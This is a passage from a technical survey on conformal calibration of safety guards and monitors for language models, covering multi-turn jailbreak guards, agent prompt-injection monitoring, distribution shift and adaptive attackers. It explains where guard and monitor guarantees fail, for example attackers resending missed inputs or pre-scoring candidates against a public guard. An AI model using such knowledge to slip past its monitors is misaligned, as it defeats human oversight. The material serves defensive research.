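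Zhang and colleagues combine the two scores in several ways. The simplest is to add a logarithm of the guard's probability to the distance. Each score can also have its own threshold. If either alarm can stop the conversation, each threshold can use the full limit α, because the system is late only if both alarms are late. If the system waits for both alarms, each threshold gets α/2, because one late alarm is enough to make the system late. For the company's 2% limit, waiting for both alarms would put each threshold at the fifth lowest score instead of the tenth. Zhang and colleagues also describe a less strict correction that uses the tendency of the two scores to fail on the same conversations.

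In tests of the method, one language model attacked another with 13 known strategies across ten topics. One pair of datasets used Gemini models and another used GPT models. A third pair, SA-WC, combines attack prompts written by human red-teamers with benign conversations from real chatbot users. Each pair has a normal version and a high-compliance (HC) version, in which the model under attack follows instructions that make it easier to jailbreak.

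The attacking and responding models labelled their own messages. Three people checked a 10% sample of the malicious conversations from the HC datasets and agreed with 95.5% of the labels on average. All three gave the same label for 90.4% of turns.

### How many attacks got through

Across all combinations of datasets and guards, Zhang and colleagues found no violations of the guarantee beyond what chance would explain. They then compared Conf-Guard with six existing guards at a 5% false-refusal rate. The attack success rate is the share of malicious conversations in which the user sees an unsafe response.

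| Dataset | Attack success, best existing guard | Attack success, Conf-Guard | Limit α behind the Conf-Guard threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 9.6% | 10.1% | 26.5% |
| Gemini-HC | 13.0% | 12.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-HC | 3.8% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| SA-WC | 31.4% | 19.8% | 42.5% |
| SA-WC-HC | 56.2% | 47.2% | 55.5% |

Conf-Guard's advantage over the best existing guard is small on most datasets. The margin of error is about 4.6 percentage points on Gemini-HC and 10.6 on SA-WC-HC, which has only 89 malicious test conversations. Conf-Guard has a more consistent advantage over the guard that supplied its probability, which it outperformed about 92% of the time.

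The limits in the last column show how hard it is to achieve a strict certificate. On SA-WC-HC, keeping false refusals to 5% meant accepting a limit of 55.5% on successful attacks. Even with 15% false refusals, 19.1% of attacks got through. A 5% limit on attacks like these would require refusing many more benign conversations. The model-written attacks were much easier to detect, so a company that calibrates only on synthetic attacks may expect far better protection than it will get against human attackers.

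SA-WC's lower attack success rate is also partly due to the model's own refusals. The highest rate for any guard on that dataset was 51.2%, so about half of the attacks probably fail without a guard. If so, Conf-Guard's 19.8% rate means that nearly two-fifths of the attacks that would succeed without a guard still succeed with it.

Giving a guard model the earlier turns did not reliably improve its performance. At a 5% false-refusal rate on Gemini-HC, Llama Guard 3 let through 73.1% of attacks when given the whole conversation and 47.6% when given only the latest turn. On SA-WC-HC, it performed about equally well with either input.

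Zhang and colleagues also calibrated on subsets of 15, 30, 45 and 60 malicious conversations from Gemini-HC. The guarantee held at every size, and the results with 60 were close to those with all 416. However, with a 20% limit and no tied scores, the true miss rate follows a Beta distribution with a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points for 15 conversations, 5 for 60 and 2 for 416. When Zhang and colleagues redrew the sample 200 times at each of the smaller sizes, the spread narrowed in the same way. These tests used the same attack strategies for calibration and testing, and the guarantee sometimes failed on strategies missing from the calibration set.

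### Agents that act before they answer

An agent can do harm before its final message. For example, it might read a forged invoice, pay the wrong account and then report that it has paid the bill. A guard that scores only the final message would not detect the mistaken payment.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, calibrate on the agent's whole run, including documents it retrieved, tools it used and its final answer. They show that the rate of accepted failures is the sum of two parts:

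$$P(\text{accepted, bad answer}) + P(\text{accepted, good answer, earlier failure})$$

Calibrating on labels for final answers limits only the first part of the true failure rate. If that part were 1% and the second were 3%, the reported failure rate would be 1% when the true rate was 4%.

They combine the scores of a run's steps into one score:

$$S_{\text{run}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{T}(1 - S_j)$$

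Ten steps that each score 0.05 give a combined score of 0.40, the same as a single step that scores 0.40. Unlike the maximum, this formula can detect a run in which many steps are slightly suspicious. The combined score never falls as the run continues, so the system can intervene as soon as the score passes the threshold. As with Conf-Guard, the steps may depend on each other in any way, as long as complete runs are exchangeable.

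Their guarantee, like *CORA*'s, limits a joint rate, so an operator who wants to limit the share of attacks that succeed should calibrate only on attacked runs. The operator would also need a deadline like Conf-Guard's, because an alarm after the payment would be too late.

### An audit of activation monitors

Gao's audit of the activation monitors described earlier shows that scores for individual steps or attempts can be misleading. In AgentDojo, an agent benchmark, attackers hide instructions in the text a tool returns. Gao had an agent attempt each case ten times. The monitor read the agent's activations just after the agent received the hidden instructions and predicted whether the agent would carry them out.

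Gao set thresholds using the highest score among each case's safe attempts, which limits the share of cases with at least one false alarm. The test included 75 cases with a safe attempt and 38 with an unsafe one, and 31 cases had both.

| Monitor | Unsafe cases detected, 5% limit | False alarms, 5% limit | Unsafe cases detected, 10% limit | False alarms, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text and metadata | 2 of 38 | 2 of 75 | 22 of 38 | 15 of 75 |
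| Activations at the last token | 2 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 20 of 38 | 14 of 75 |
| Text and last-token activations | 1 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 22 of 38 | 15 of 75 |
| Activations averaged over the request | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 | 0 of 75 |

The monitor in the last row scored well on the usual measure, AUROC, but detected none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting. Its AUROC, the chance that a random unsafe attempt scores higher than a random safe one, was 0.922. AUROC averages over all pairs of safe and unsafe attempts, whereas a strict false-alarm limit depends only on the highest-scoring safe attempts. If every unsafe attempt scored above 92% of safe attempts but below the other 8%, AUROC would be 0.92, and no threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect any unsafe attempts. Taking the highest score from several safe attempts per case raises the threshold further.

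At the 10% setting, the other three monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, so the calibration and test cases probably differed. The detection result is less certain because the test had fewer than the 40 unsafe cases Gao had set in advance as the minimum. Activation monitors may still be useful. In two other contexts, adding activations to a text-based monitor raised the share detected at the 5% setting, from 38% to 64% in one and from 61% to 72% in the other.

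The choice of unit also affected the results. At the 5% setting, the text-based monitor detected 5 of 14 unsafe cases with one attempt per case and 2 of 38 with ten. An operator whose agent retries failed tasks therefore needs to calibrate on the whole set of retries, while one whose agent tries only once should calibrate on single attempts.

The 23 safe cases that were too few to support even a 10% limit came from tests of an agent working in a web browser. The test runs contained 2,237 scored actions, but many came from the same few task templates, so Gao counted templates instead of actions. If a threshold had a true false-alarm rate of 10%, there would be an 8.9% chance that all 23 templates stayed at or below the threshold, which is more than the 5% failure probability Gao allowed. Scoring more actions from the same 23 templates would not lower that chance.

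## Keeping the guarantee when traffic changes

The guarantees described so far assume that future conversations come from the same source as the calibration set. A company that calibrates in January may have new users, a revised content policy and a new guard by June. Some changes leave the threshold valid, and others make the old calibration set useless.

### What can change

A change in the share of harmful traffic does the least damage. The company computed λ from harmful conversations alone, so if harmful attempts become more common but otherwise look the same, the guard still misses 2% of them. The false-refusal rate also stays the same. Only rates that mix the two classes, such as the joint rate, change. But a surge often comes from a new jailbreak, which changes the kind of harm as well as the amount.

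The mix of topics or languages can also change within a class. Suppose the guard misses 1.5% of harmful conversations in English and 6.5% in other languages. If 90% of harmful conversations are in English, the overall miss rate is 2%. If that share falls to 60%, the overall miss rate rises to 3.5%, even though the guard works as well as before in every language.

A new policy changes the labels. Suppose the company bans something it used to allow, and reviewers find that 40 of its 2,000 benign conversations now count as harmful. Moving them to the harmful set brings it to 540 conversations, 7% of them newly banned. But if the benign set was a random sample, newly banned conversations make up about 2% of all traffic. Only 0.5% of traffic was already harmful, so the new category is about 80% of harmful traffic. A 2% limit on the pooled set permits nine misses, and if all nine were among those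 40, the guard would miss about 18% of harmful traffic. A separate threshold for the new category avoids this, although 40 examples cannot support a limit below 2.4%.

A new version of the guard produces different scores, so the old λ no longer has the same meaning. A new version of the main model changes the responses that an output guard scores and what users write next, but it does not affect an input guard's score for a single prompt. Labels that depend on the response change too, because the new model may refuse requests that the old one answered.

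### How far a small change can move the error rate

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

$$d_{\text{TV}}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

A missed harmful conversation is one such event. If the old and new distributions of harmful scores are at distance ε, then

$$\text{missed-harm rate} \le \alpha + \varepsilon$$

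on average over calibration sets. This follows from a more general result by Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*.

The bound holds for any kind of change, but it quickly becomes useless. Suppose harmful scores follow a normal distribution, λ misses exactly 2% of them, and then all harmful scores fall by the same amount:

| Fall in harmful scores (standard deviations) | Distance ε | Bound on missed harm | Actual missed harm |
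|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.0% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| 0.25 | 9.9% | 11.9% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 19.7% | 21.7% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 38.3% | 40.3% | 14.6% |

The bound is loose here because it allows for the worst case, in which every changed conversation falls below the threshold. That can happen with a jailbreak that the guard always misses. If 5% of harmful traffic switches to one, the missed-harm rate rises to 6.9%, just under the bound of 7%.

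The guarantee weakens most, relative to the limit, when the limit is strict, because the distance ε is added to the limit α. If α is 0.1% and ε is 1%, the guarantee allows a rate of 1.1%, eleven times the target. Barber and colleagues also give a bound that multiplies α instead, but it needs stronger assumptions about how the data changed.

Only the distance between scores matters, and it is never larger than the distance between the texts. This is how one scorer in *ConformalGuard* could stay within its limit on emails from a visibly different source. But estimating ε for harmful scores requires labelled harmful conversations from the new traffic. A company with enough of these conversations to show that ε is below 1% could recalibrate on them instead.

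### Correcting for a known change in the mix

If the company knows how the mix has changed, it can give more weight to calibration conversations that have become more common. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, prove that this restores the average guarantee when only the inputs change and the relation between input and label stays the same. Each conversation's weight w is the ratio of its probability in new traffic to its probability in old traffic. For missed harm, the company picks the highest λ that satisfies

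$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,S_i<\lambda} w_i + w_{n+1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i + w_{n+1}} \le \alpha$$

where w with the subscript n + 1 is the new conversation's weight. With equal weights, this is the earlier counting rule.

Suppose 400 of the 500 harmful calibration conversations are in English and 100 in Spanish, but half of new harmful conversations are in Spanish. Each English conversation then has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each Spanish one has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The 500 weights add up to 500. For a new Spanish conversation and a 2% limit, the missed calibration conversations can have a total weight of at most 0.02 × 502.5 − 2.5 = 7.55. The guard could miss three Spanish conversations or twelve English ones, whereas the unweighted rule would allow nine in either language.

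Unequal weights leave the company with less information. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which is 320 in this example. If Spanish rose to 90% of harmful traffic, it would be 123. The average guarantee would still hold, but the true missed-harm rate would vary more from one calibration set to another.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings. They computed intervals meant to contain 90% of new measurements, then checked them on a sample with a different mix of wing designs and conditions. Across 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal intervals contained 82.2% of the measurements. Weighted intervals contained 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. Weighting also made coverage vary more between splits because it reduced the effective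 sample size.

To estimate the weights, they trained a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. An input's weight is p/(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the input is new. This method requires no labels, and it can work for missed harm too. If the text determines whether a conversation is harmful, the weights for harmful conversations differ from those for all traffic only by a constant factor, which cancels in the formula.

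Weighting faces two obstacles in content safety. The harmful calibration set must be a random sample of old harmful traffic, which rules out a set built by red-teamers. Also, if only 0.5% of traffic is harmful, the classifier will learn mainly how benign conversations have changed, so its weights for harmful ones may be inaccurate. When the company knows which languages or topics are involved, a separate threshold for each is safer because the guarantee then holds for any mix of them.

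A jailbreak that never appeared in the old traffic would need an infinite weight, so weighting cannot correct for it. Even in the wing data, one type of classifier sometimes assigned a 100% probability that an input was new, and the researchers had to cap its probabilities at 99%.

According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, Podkopaev and Ramdas extended the method in 2021 to handle changes in the share of each class. A company that calibrates on each class separately does not need this extension, because every harmful conversation would get the same weight.

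### Giving recent conversations more weight

Often the company suspects that traffic is drifting but doesn't know how. Barber and colleagues handle this with weights that the user fixes in advance, usually larger for recent examples. One choice is ρ for the newest example, ρ² for the one before it and so on, with ρ slightly below 1. The rule for λ is the same, with a weight of 1 for the new conversation. The error rate is then at most

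$$\alpha + \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i d_i}{1+\sum_{i=1}^n w_i}$$

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the sequence of scores and the same sequence with example i and the new one swapped. If the conversations are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between their two distributions. Old examples may have large distances, but their small weights limit the effect. If nothing has changed, every dᵢ is zero and the original guarantee holds exactly. Weights estimated with a classifier do not have this property. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach to losses that come in degrees.

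Weighting by recency again reduces the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.99, the weights of the company's 500 harmful conversations add up to about 98. A 2% limit therefore permits missed conversations with a total weight of only 0.99, which is about one recent miss or 20 misses from 300 conversations ago.

The bound is useful only when the distribution drifts slowly. If the distribution moves by at most ε with each harmful conversation, the added error is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ), or 200ε when ρ is 0.99. This limit stays below one percentage point only if the distribution moves by less than half a percentage point per 100 harmful conversations. If the distribution changed suddenly k harmful conversations ago, the added error is at most ρᵏ. That limit is still 37 percentage points after 100 harmful conversations and falls below one percentage point only after 459. By then, the company could discard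 the older data and calibrate on the 459 new conversations.

The method did better in practice than these bounds suggest. Barber and colleagues predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years, using intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary conformal intervals did so 85.2% of the time, and weighted ones with ρ = 0.99 did so 89.0%. In a simulation with two sudden changes, weighting raised coverage from 83.5% to 88.4%.

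### Adjusting the threshold as outcomes arrive

Weights require some idea of how traffic is changing. An alternative is to watch the errors and correct the threshold after each one. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed target α with a working rate αₜ, which they update after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

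For missed harm, t counts harmful conversations, errₜ is 1 if the guard missed conversation t and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. The company computes each new threshold with αₜ in place of α. A miss lowers αₜ and makes the guard stricter, while a catch makes it slightly more lenient. If αₜ falls below 0, the guard flags everything.

Suppose α is 2%, αₜ starts at 2% and γ is 0.005, the value that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments. Each catch raises αₜ by 0.01 percentage points, and each miss lowers it by 0.49 points. After one miss, αₜ is 1.51%, and it takes 49 catches to return to 2%. After five misses in a row, αₜ is −0.45%, and the guard flags everything for at least the next 45 harmful conversations. If 0.5% of traffic is harmful, the guard blocks about 9,000 conversations in that time.

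Let ē be the share of the first T harmful conversations that the guard missed. When αₜ starts at α, and α is at most 50%, Gibbs and Candès prove that

$$|\bar e - \alpha| \le \frac{1-\alpha+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

This guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, however the traffic changes. The proof adds up the updates to the working rate. Because that rate always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, deviations above the target error rate must nearly cancel those below it.

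But the bound takes a long time to become useful. In the example, it keeps the average within 19.7 percentage points of the target after 1,000 harmful conversations, 2.0 points after 10,000 and 0.2 points after 100,000. If 0.5% of conversations are harmful, it takes 20 million conversations to see 100,000 harmful ones. A step size of 0.05 reduces the bound after 1,000 harmful conversations to 2.1 points, but a single miss can then push αₜ from 2% to −2.9%. The guard then flags everything for at least 29 harmful conversations.

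The long-run average can also hide a cluster of misses. If the guard catches 1,000 easy attacks in a row, αₜ rises from 2% to 12%. The guard could then miss 25 new attacks in a row before it starts flagging everything. The average miss rate over all 1,025 attacks would be 2.4%.

In their main example, Gibbs and Candès predicted stock volatility with a target error rate of 10%. The adaptive method's error rate over two-year windows stayed close to the target on all 12 stocks they examined. A fixed level failed badly on some of them, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

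Later work improves behaviour over shorter periods. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the error within a time window without requiring the user to know how fast the data are changing. As new data arrive, *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises how it treats past data, but keeps the same update for αₜ and the same long-run guarantee.

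All these methods need outcome labels, which is the main difficulty for a guard. Blocked conversations often have no outcome, and missed harm may go unnoticed. If the company confirmed every catch but learned of only one miss in five, the update would hold the observed miss rate at 2% while the true rate was about 9.3%. To avoid this, reviewers would have to label a random sample of all traffic, including blocked conversations, and updates would come only as fast as reviewers found harmful conversations.

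### Adaptive thresholds on language-model outputs

Kotte tested adaptive thresholds on the extraction and question-answering tasks described earlier, calibrating on one dataset and deploying on another, such as from news articles to social media posts. The tests covered 16 such transfers across different models, each with a 10% limit on errors among released answers.

The fixed threshold exceeded the limit on 14 of the 16 transfers, as did the adaptive threshold at each of seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. The runs that met the limit released almost nothing. The models were wrong between 40% and 84% of the time on the new datasets. By the formula in the earlier section on withholding, any method would have to withhold at least a third of the answers to meet the limit, and more than four-fifths in the worst case.

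The adaptive result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the update rule as printed has the wrong sign. It makes release easier after an error and harder after a correct or withheld answer, the reverse of Gibbs and Candès's update. This can push the threshold to either extreme. At a step size of 0.01, half of the runs withheld 10% of answers or less, and five runs withheld at least 75%.

Correcting the sign would probably not have met the limit either, because Kotte's update tracks errors as a share of all answers and counts withheld answers as correct. If it held that share at 10% while withholding half of the answers, 20% of the released ones would be wrong.

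Kotte also tested a monitor with full feedback, meaning that it receives feedback on whether each answer was right, even the ones it withheld. For each threshold, the monitor keeps an upper confidence bound that is valid at every point in time, and it releases answers only at a threshold whose bound is within the limit. It certified no threshold on any of the 16 transfers, so it released nothing and never exceeded the limit. It released more answers on easier tasks. With a 10% limit, it released 65% of one model's structured-data outputs, all of them correct. With a 40% limit on finding names in text, it released 97% of another set of outputs, with an average error of 25.8%.

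The monitor's bound covers the average error to date at a given threshold, so a sudden rise in error after a long period of low error would take time to show up.

Adaptive thresholds did much better when the change was gradual. When Kotte split datasets by their original order, so that later items differed somewhat from earlier ones, the fixed threshold exceeded the limit in 15 of 25 cases and the adaptive one in 1. When Kotte made difficult examples up to three times as common, the fixed threshold's failure rate rose from 8% to 56%, while the adaptive one's stayed below 12%. However, if the update uses the sign printed in the paper, it keeps making the threshold stricter while observed errors are low, so part of the improvement may come from withholding more answers.

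### Detecting a new source of jailbreaks

The company can keep the threshold fixed instead of adjusting it continuously, and watch for signs that it no longer applies. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a stream of attack prompts still comes from one of the attack methods used for calibration. The test should raise an alarm when a new method appears, but not when the stream switches between known methods.

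Their detector, Persist-3, reads the internal representation of each prompt in the model under attack. For each known source k, it measures how far the prompt lies from that source's typical examples. It then computes a conformal p-value, pₖ, by comparing this distance with those of calibration prompts from the same source. A small p-value means that the prompt would be unusual for that source. Persist-3 then combines the p-values in three steps:

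1. For each source, it averages −log pₖ over the last ten prompts.
2. It takes the minimum of these averages over all known sources, which measures how badly the best-fitting source explains the stream.
3. It raises an alarm when this minimum stays at or above a cut-off for three consecutive prompts.

The minimum matters because a stream from one known source will look unusual compared with all the others. An alarm therefore requires strong evidence against every known source. In one set of tests, the cut-off was 2.39, which corresponds to a geometric mean p-value of about 9% against the best-fitting source.

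Qian and colleagues tested the detector with eleven attack methods and four language models, holding out one method at a time as the new source. Each stream had 1,000 prompts and switched source halfway through. They compared Persist-3 with SR-DKW, a detector that adds up evidence over the whole stream.

Persist-3 detected 45.8% of switches to a new source, and the cumulative detector detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source, and each raised one in less than 1% of switches between known sources. The cumulative detector detects more because it can add up weak evidence over hundreds of prompts. When the researchers limited it to a window of ten prompts, its detection rate fell to 37.7%. Persist-3's advantage is that each decision depends only on the last 12 prompts, so the old source soon stops affecting the result.

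New methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect. Across the eleven methods, the detection rate correlated at 0.98 with distance from the nearest known source, measured by average evidence.

In a further test, the system sent every prompt for stricter review once an alarm had sounded. Qian and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Llama 2 7B with two existing jailbreak detectors, MTK and Prompt Guard 2:

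| System | Successful attacks intercepted | Extra prompts sent for review |
|---|---|---|
| MTK alone | 39.7% | – |
| MTK with Persist-3 | 47.1% | 8.0% |
| MTK with cumulative detector | 49.7% | 10.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 alone | 30.4% | – |
| Prompt Guard 2 with Persist-3 | 37.4% | 12.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 with cumulative detector | 40.0% | 16.1% |

The monitors thus escalated another 7 to 10 percentage points of the attacks that had originally succeeded, assuming that review always prevents the harmful response. The streams contained only attack prompts, so the test did not measure how the monitors would affect ordinary users. Most prompts in real traffic are benign and would not match any known attack, so the operator would first have to separate out the suspicious ones. An alarm also does not show that the missed-harm rate has risen, because the guard may handle the new attacks well.

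### Changes that leave the p-values uniform

A more general test for change also uses conformal p-values. If the data are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, successive p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A conformal test martingale bets against uniformity, like the betting bound described earlier, and its wealth grows when the p-values depart from uniformity in a way the bets were designed to detect. Under exchangeability, its wealth has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so the company can check it after every conversation.

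But the data can change while the p-values stay uniform. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs a large change that no test of these p-values can detect. The data are pairs (x, y) from a normal distribution, and the score measures how likely y is given x. When the average pair moved from (0, 0) to (2, 2), the martingale's wealth grew beyond 10²⁵⁵. A larger move, to (20, 10), split the old and new data into two completely separate clusters, but the p-values stayed uniform and wealth did not grow, because the score depended only on the relation between x and y, which was the same in both clusters.

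In this example, failing to detect the change does no harm, because predictions based on the same score remain valid. The same would be true of a guard if the company monitored its harm scores on labelled harmful conversations, because the missed-harm rate stays the same as long as the distribution of those scores does. Monitoring something else is risky because it can miss changes that affect the guard. Qian and colleagues prove that their detectors cannot flag a new attack whose p-values have the same distribution as a known attack's, but such an attack could still get lower scores from a separate guard.

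Hallberg Szabadváry suggests combining several scores or running a separate test on each. Separate tests need a correction for multiple testing, which makes each one less sensitive.

Monitoring unlabelled traffic has a similar weakness. Suppose 0.5% of conversations are harmful, and the guard flags 98% of those and 2% of benign ones, which comes to 2.48% of all traffic. If a new jailbreak lets half of the harmful conversations through, the share flagged falls to 2.24%. A drop in the false-refusal rate from 2% to 1.76% would have the same effect, so the company could not tell from the share flagged whether the guard had failed seriously or improved slightly.

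Labelled audits test the missed-harm rate directly, but they need many harmful examples. Suppose the company checks 100 fresh harmful conversations and raises an alarm if the guard missed six or more. The chance of a false alarm is 1.5% if the true rate is still 2%, but the chance of detecting a rise to 5% is only 38%.

The betting test described earlier can combine evidence from successive audits. To test for a miss rate above 2%, the company could multiply its wealth by 2.47 after each miss and by 0.97 after each catch. If the miss rate never exceeds 2%, the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Four misses in a row would trigger an alarm. At a steady 5% miss rate, an alarm would take roughly 180 harmful conversations.

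### Recalibrating after an update

The company knows in advance when it will replace a model, so it can prepare. Before switching guards, it can have the new one score live traffic while the old one still makes the decisions. Labelled conversations from this period then form the new guard's calibration set. The company can also rescore older conversations, provided they weren't used to develop the new guard and still resemble current traffic.

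Replacing the main model takes more work. For single prompts, the company can generate new responses and have reviewers label them. Transcripts of longer conversations contain users' replies to the old model, so calibration needs new conversations, perhaps from red-teamers and a limited release. If the guard's decisions and the labels both depend only on prompts, the old calibration set remains valid as long as users send the same kinds of prompt.

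When traffic changes unexpectedly, the company may have few new examples at first. With 50 harmful conversations from the new traffic, it could set the threshold to its old value or the lowest of the 50 new scores, whichever is lower. The chance of missing a new harmful conversation would then be at most 1/51, just under 2%, regardless of the old traffic. The company might refuse many benign conversations at this threshold, but it could raise the threshold as reviewers label more of the new traffic.

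## What adaptive attackers do to the guarantee

An adaptive attacker chooses inputs in response to what the guard blocks, whereas some other changes in traffic have nothing to do with the guard. A 2% limit on missed harm does not limit how often the attacker succeeds. The company can still prove something about attackers, but only by assuming which inputs they can choose and how many attempts they get.

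### Where the proof fails

The guarantee is an average over harmful conversations drawn the same way as the 500 in the calibration set. With a 2% limit, the guard missed nine of those 500. An attacker who finds one of the nine and resends it will get through every time. The attacker's conversation is not exchangeable with the calibration conversations because the attacker's choice depends on the threshold and theirs did not.

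Let Q be the distribution from which the attacker draws harmful inputs. If even one harmful input scores below λ, then

$$\sup_Q P_Q(S < \lambda) = 1$$

where the left side is the highest missed-harm rate over all choices of Q. The attacker reaches it by sending only that one input. No bound below 1 is possible unless the threshold catches every harmful input, and no finite sample can show that it does. If a guard misses one harmful conversation in 10,000, a sample of 500 will contain no misses about 95% of the time.

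The attacker can find inputs that pass without knowing λ, because each refusal shows that an input scored too high and the attacker can try something different. If the guard model is public, the attacker can also score candidates privately and send only those likely to pass, so the company sees few failed attempts. Adaptive conformal inference can hold the long-run miss rate near its target even against such an attacker, but it may let through a run of attacks first.

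### Repeated attempts

Even an attacker who learns nothing can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is 1 − 0.98ᵐ:

| Attempts | 1 | 10 | 35 | 100 | 228 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one success | 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% | 99% |

An attacker who learns from refusals is more likely to succeed. If the chance of success starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point after each refusal, the attacker has a 49% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, compared with 18% if the chance stays at 2%.

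An attacker's attempts, like the turns of a conversation, are rarely independent. Depending on how the attempts are related, between 2% and 70% of attackers could succeed within 35 attempts, even if none of them learn from earlier attempts.

To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 35 independent attempts at 2%, the company would need a limit of 0.058% per attempt. An average guarantee at that level would require about 1,730 harmful examples, and the guard could miss none of them.

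Another option is to calibrate for the number of attempts directly. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, do this for a user who sends the same prompt repeatedly. A language model's answers vary at random, so a prompt that usually gets a safe answer may eventually get an unsafe one. They define T as the number of answers generated up to and including the first unsafe one, and compute a lower bound L(x) for each prompt x such that

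$$P(T \ge L(X)) \ge 1-\alpha$$

for a new prompt X. For example, if one answer in 1,000 is unsafe, the first unsafe one arrives after 1,000 answers on average. The best bound for α = 10% is only 106, because there is a 90% chance that the first 105 answers are all safe.

The method trains a model to predict how many answers a prompt can produce before an unsafe one is likely. On separate calibration prompts, it estimates how often an unsafe answer appears sooner than predicted, then picks the least cautious setting at which this happens for at most a share α of prompts. Generating thousands of answers for every calibration prompt would take too much compute, so the method uses only a sample of them. It is less likely to select prompts that need many answers, and it weights each selected prompt by the inverse of its selection probability.

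Davidov and colleagues tested this on 99,442 sentences from a toxicity dataset. A small Llama model completed each sentence from its first half, and the toxicity classifier Detoxify evaluated the result. With a 90% target, the bounds held for close to 90% of test prompts at every sampling budget, while a simpler way of allocating the budget gave invalid bounds when the budget was small. The formal guarantee is weaker than the target. With about 19,900 calibration prompts, the settings in this test and a failure probability of 5%, the theorem guarantees only that the bounds hold for about 85.6% of prompts.

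A chatbot operator could adapt the method by counting an answer as unsafe only if it is harmful and the output guard releases it. The resulting bound would show how many times a typical user could resend a prompt before seeing such an answer. It would not cover someone who rewrites the prompt after each refusal. Davidov and colleagues warn that their assumption that prompts are drawn independently from one source may fail under jailbreak attacks. The guarantee also averages over prompts, so an operator can't select the prompts with the highest bounds and expect those bounds to be equally reliable.

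### Attackers from a fixed pool

Attackers can adapt freely within a conversation without breaking the guarantee if the company draws them at random from a fixed pool, as in the earlier example from Zhang and colleagues. This is because the guard does nothing they can react to until it ends the conversation.

The argument fails once the attacker starts a second conversation, because that conversation reflects what the attacker learned when the guard ended the first. The calibration set contains only conversations from people who had no earlier experience with the guard.

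The guarantee also requires future attackers to come from the same pool as those in the calibration data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer could hire randomly selected red teams. The guarantee for a threshold calibrated on those teams' conversations covers other teams selected the same way, but criminals may have different skills, more time and stronger motives.

### Known attack methods

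A second workable assumption is that every attack uses one of several known methods. The attacker may choose the method after watching the guard, but attacks within a method must still resemble random draws from that method's calibration examples. Let Fₖ(λ) be the share of attacks by method k that score below λ, and wₖ the share of future attacks that use method k. Then

$$\text{missed-harm rate} = \sum_k w_k F_k(\lambda) \le \max_k F_k(\lambda)$$

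The company can therefore treat attack methods like categories of harm, and apply the lowest of their high-confidence thresholds to all traffic.

The company does not have to divide δ among the methods if it uses the lowest of their thresholds. As λ rises, one method's true missed-harm rate exceeds α first, and the calibration data do not affect which method that is. The lowest threshold can be too high only if that method's own threshold is too high, which has a probability of at most δ. With α and δ both at 5%, the company needs 59 independent examples of each method, so its 500 harmful conversations could cover at most eight methods.

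A certificate for attacked prompts, such as the one in *C-SafeGen*, covers new prompts made by the same procedure as the calibration prompts. An attacker who reruns that procedure against the certified system will produce different prompts, which the certificate does not cover.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on unfamiliar attacks by calibrating it on 10 of their 13 attack strategies and applying it to the other three. They used the dataset in which the Gemini model under attack is unusually compliant. The guarantee held in most cases but failed in some, for example when Prompt Guard 2 supplied the harm score.

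This was a mild test of adaptation. The same language model carried out all 13 strategies, so the unfamiliar attacks probably shared much of their style with the familiar ones. The attacker also didn't revise the three held-out strategies to get past the calibrated threshold. The results suggest that a threshold may hold against a new attack method developed for other purposes, but they are much weaker evidence that it would hold against an attacker who studies the guard.

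### Small changes to an input

Robust conformal prediction assumes a limit on how far the attacker can alter an input. Suppose no permitted change can lower the harm score s by more than M. The company computes λ from unaltered harmful examples as usual, then sets the threshold to λ − M. If the attacker changes x to x̃, the guard misses x̃ only if s(x̃) < λ − M. The original score s(x) must then be below λ, which happens with probability at most α.

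M is hard to find for a large neural network. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) explains Gendler and colleagues' 2021 approach, which uses randomized smoothing. The system adds random noise to many copies of an input, averages their scores and converts the average to the scale of a standard normal distribution. If the noise has standard deviation σ, moving the input by a distance ε changes the converted score by at most ε/σ. If σ is 0.5 and ε is 0.25, a threshold of 0.50 on the original scale would fall to 0.31.

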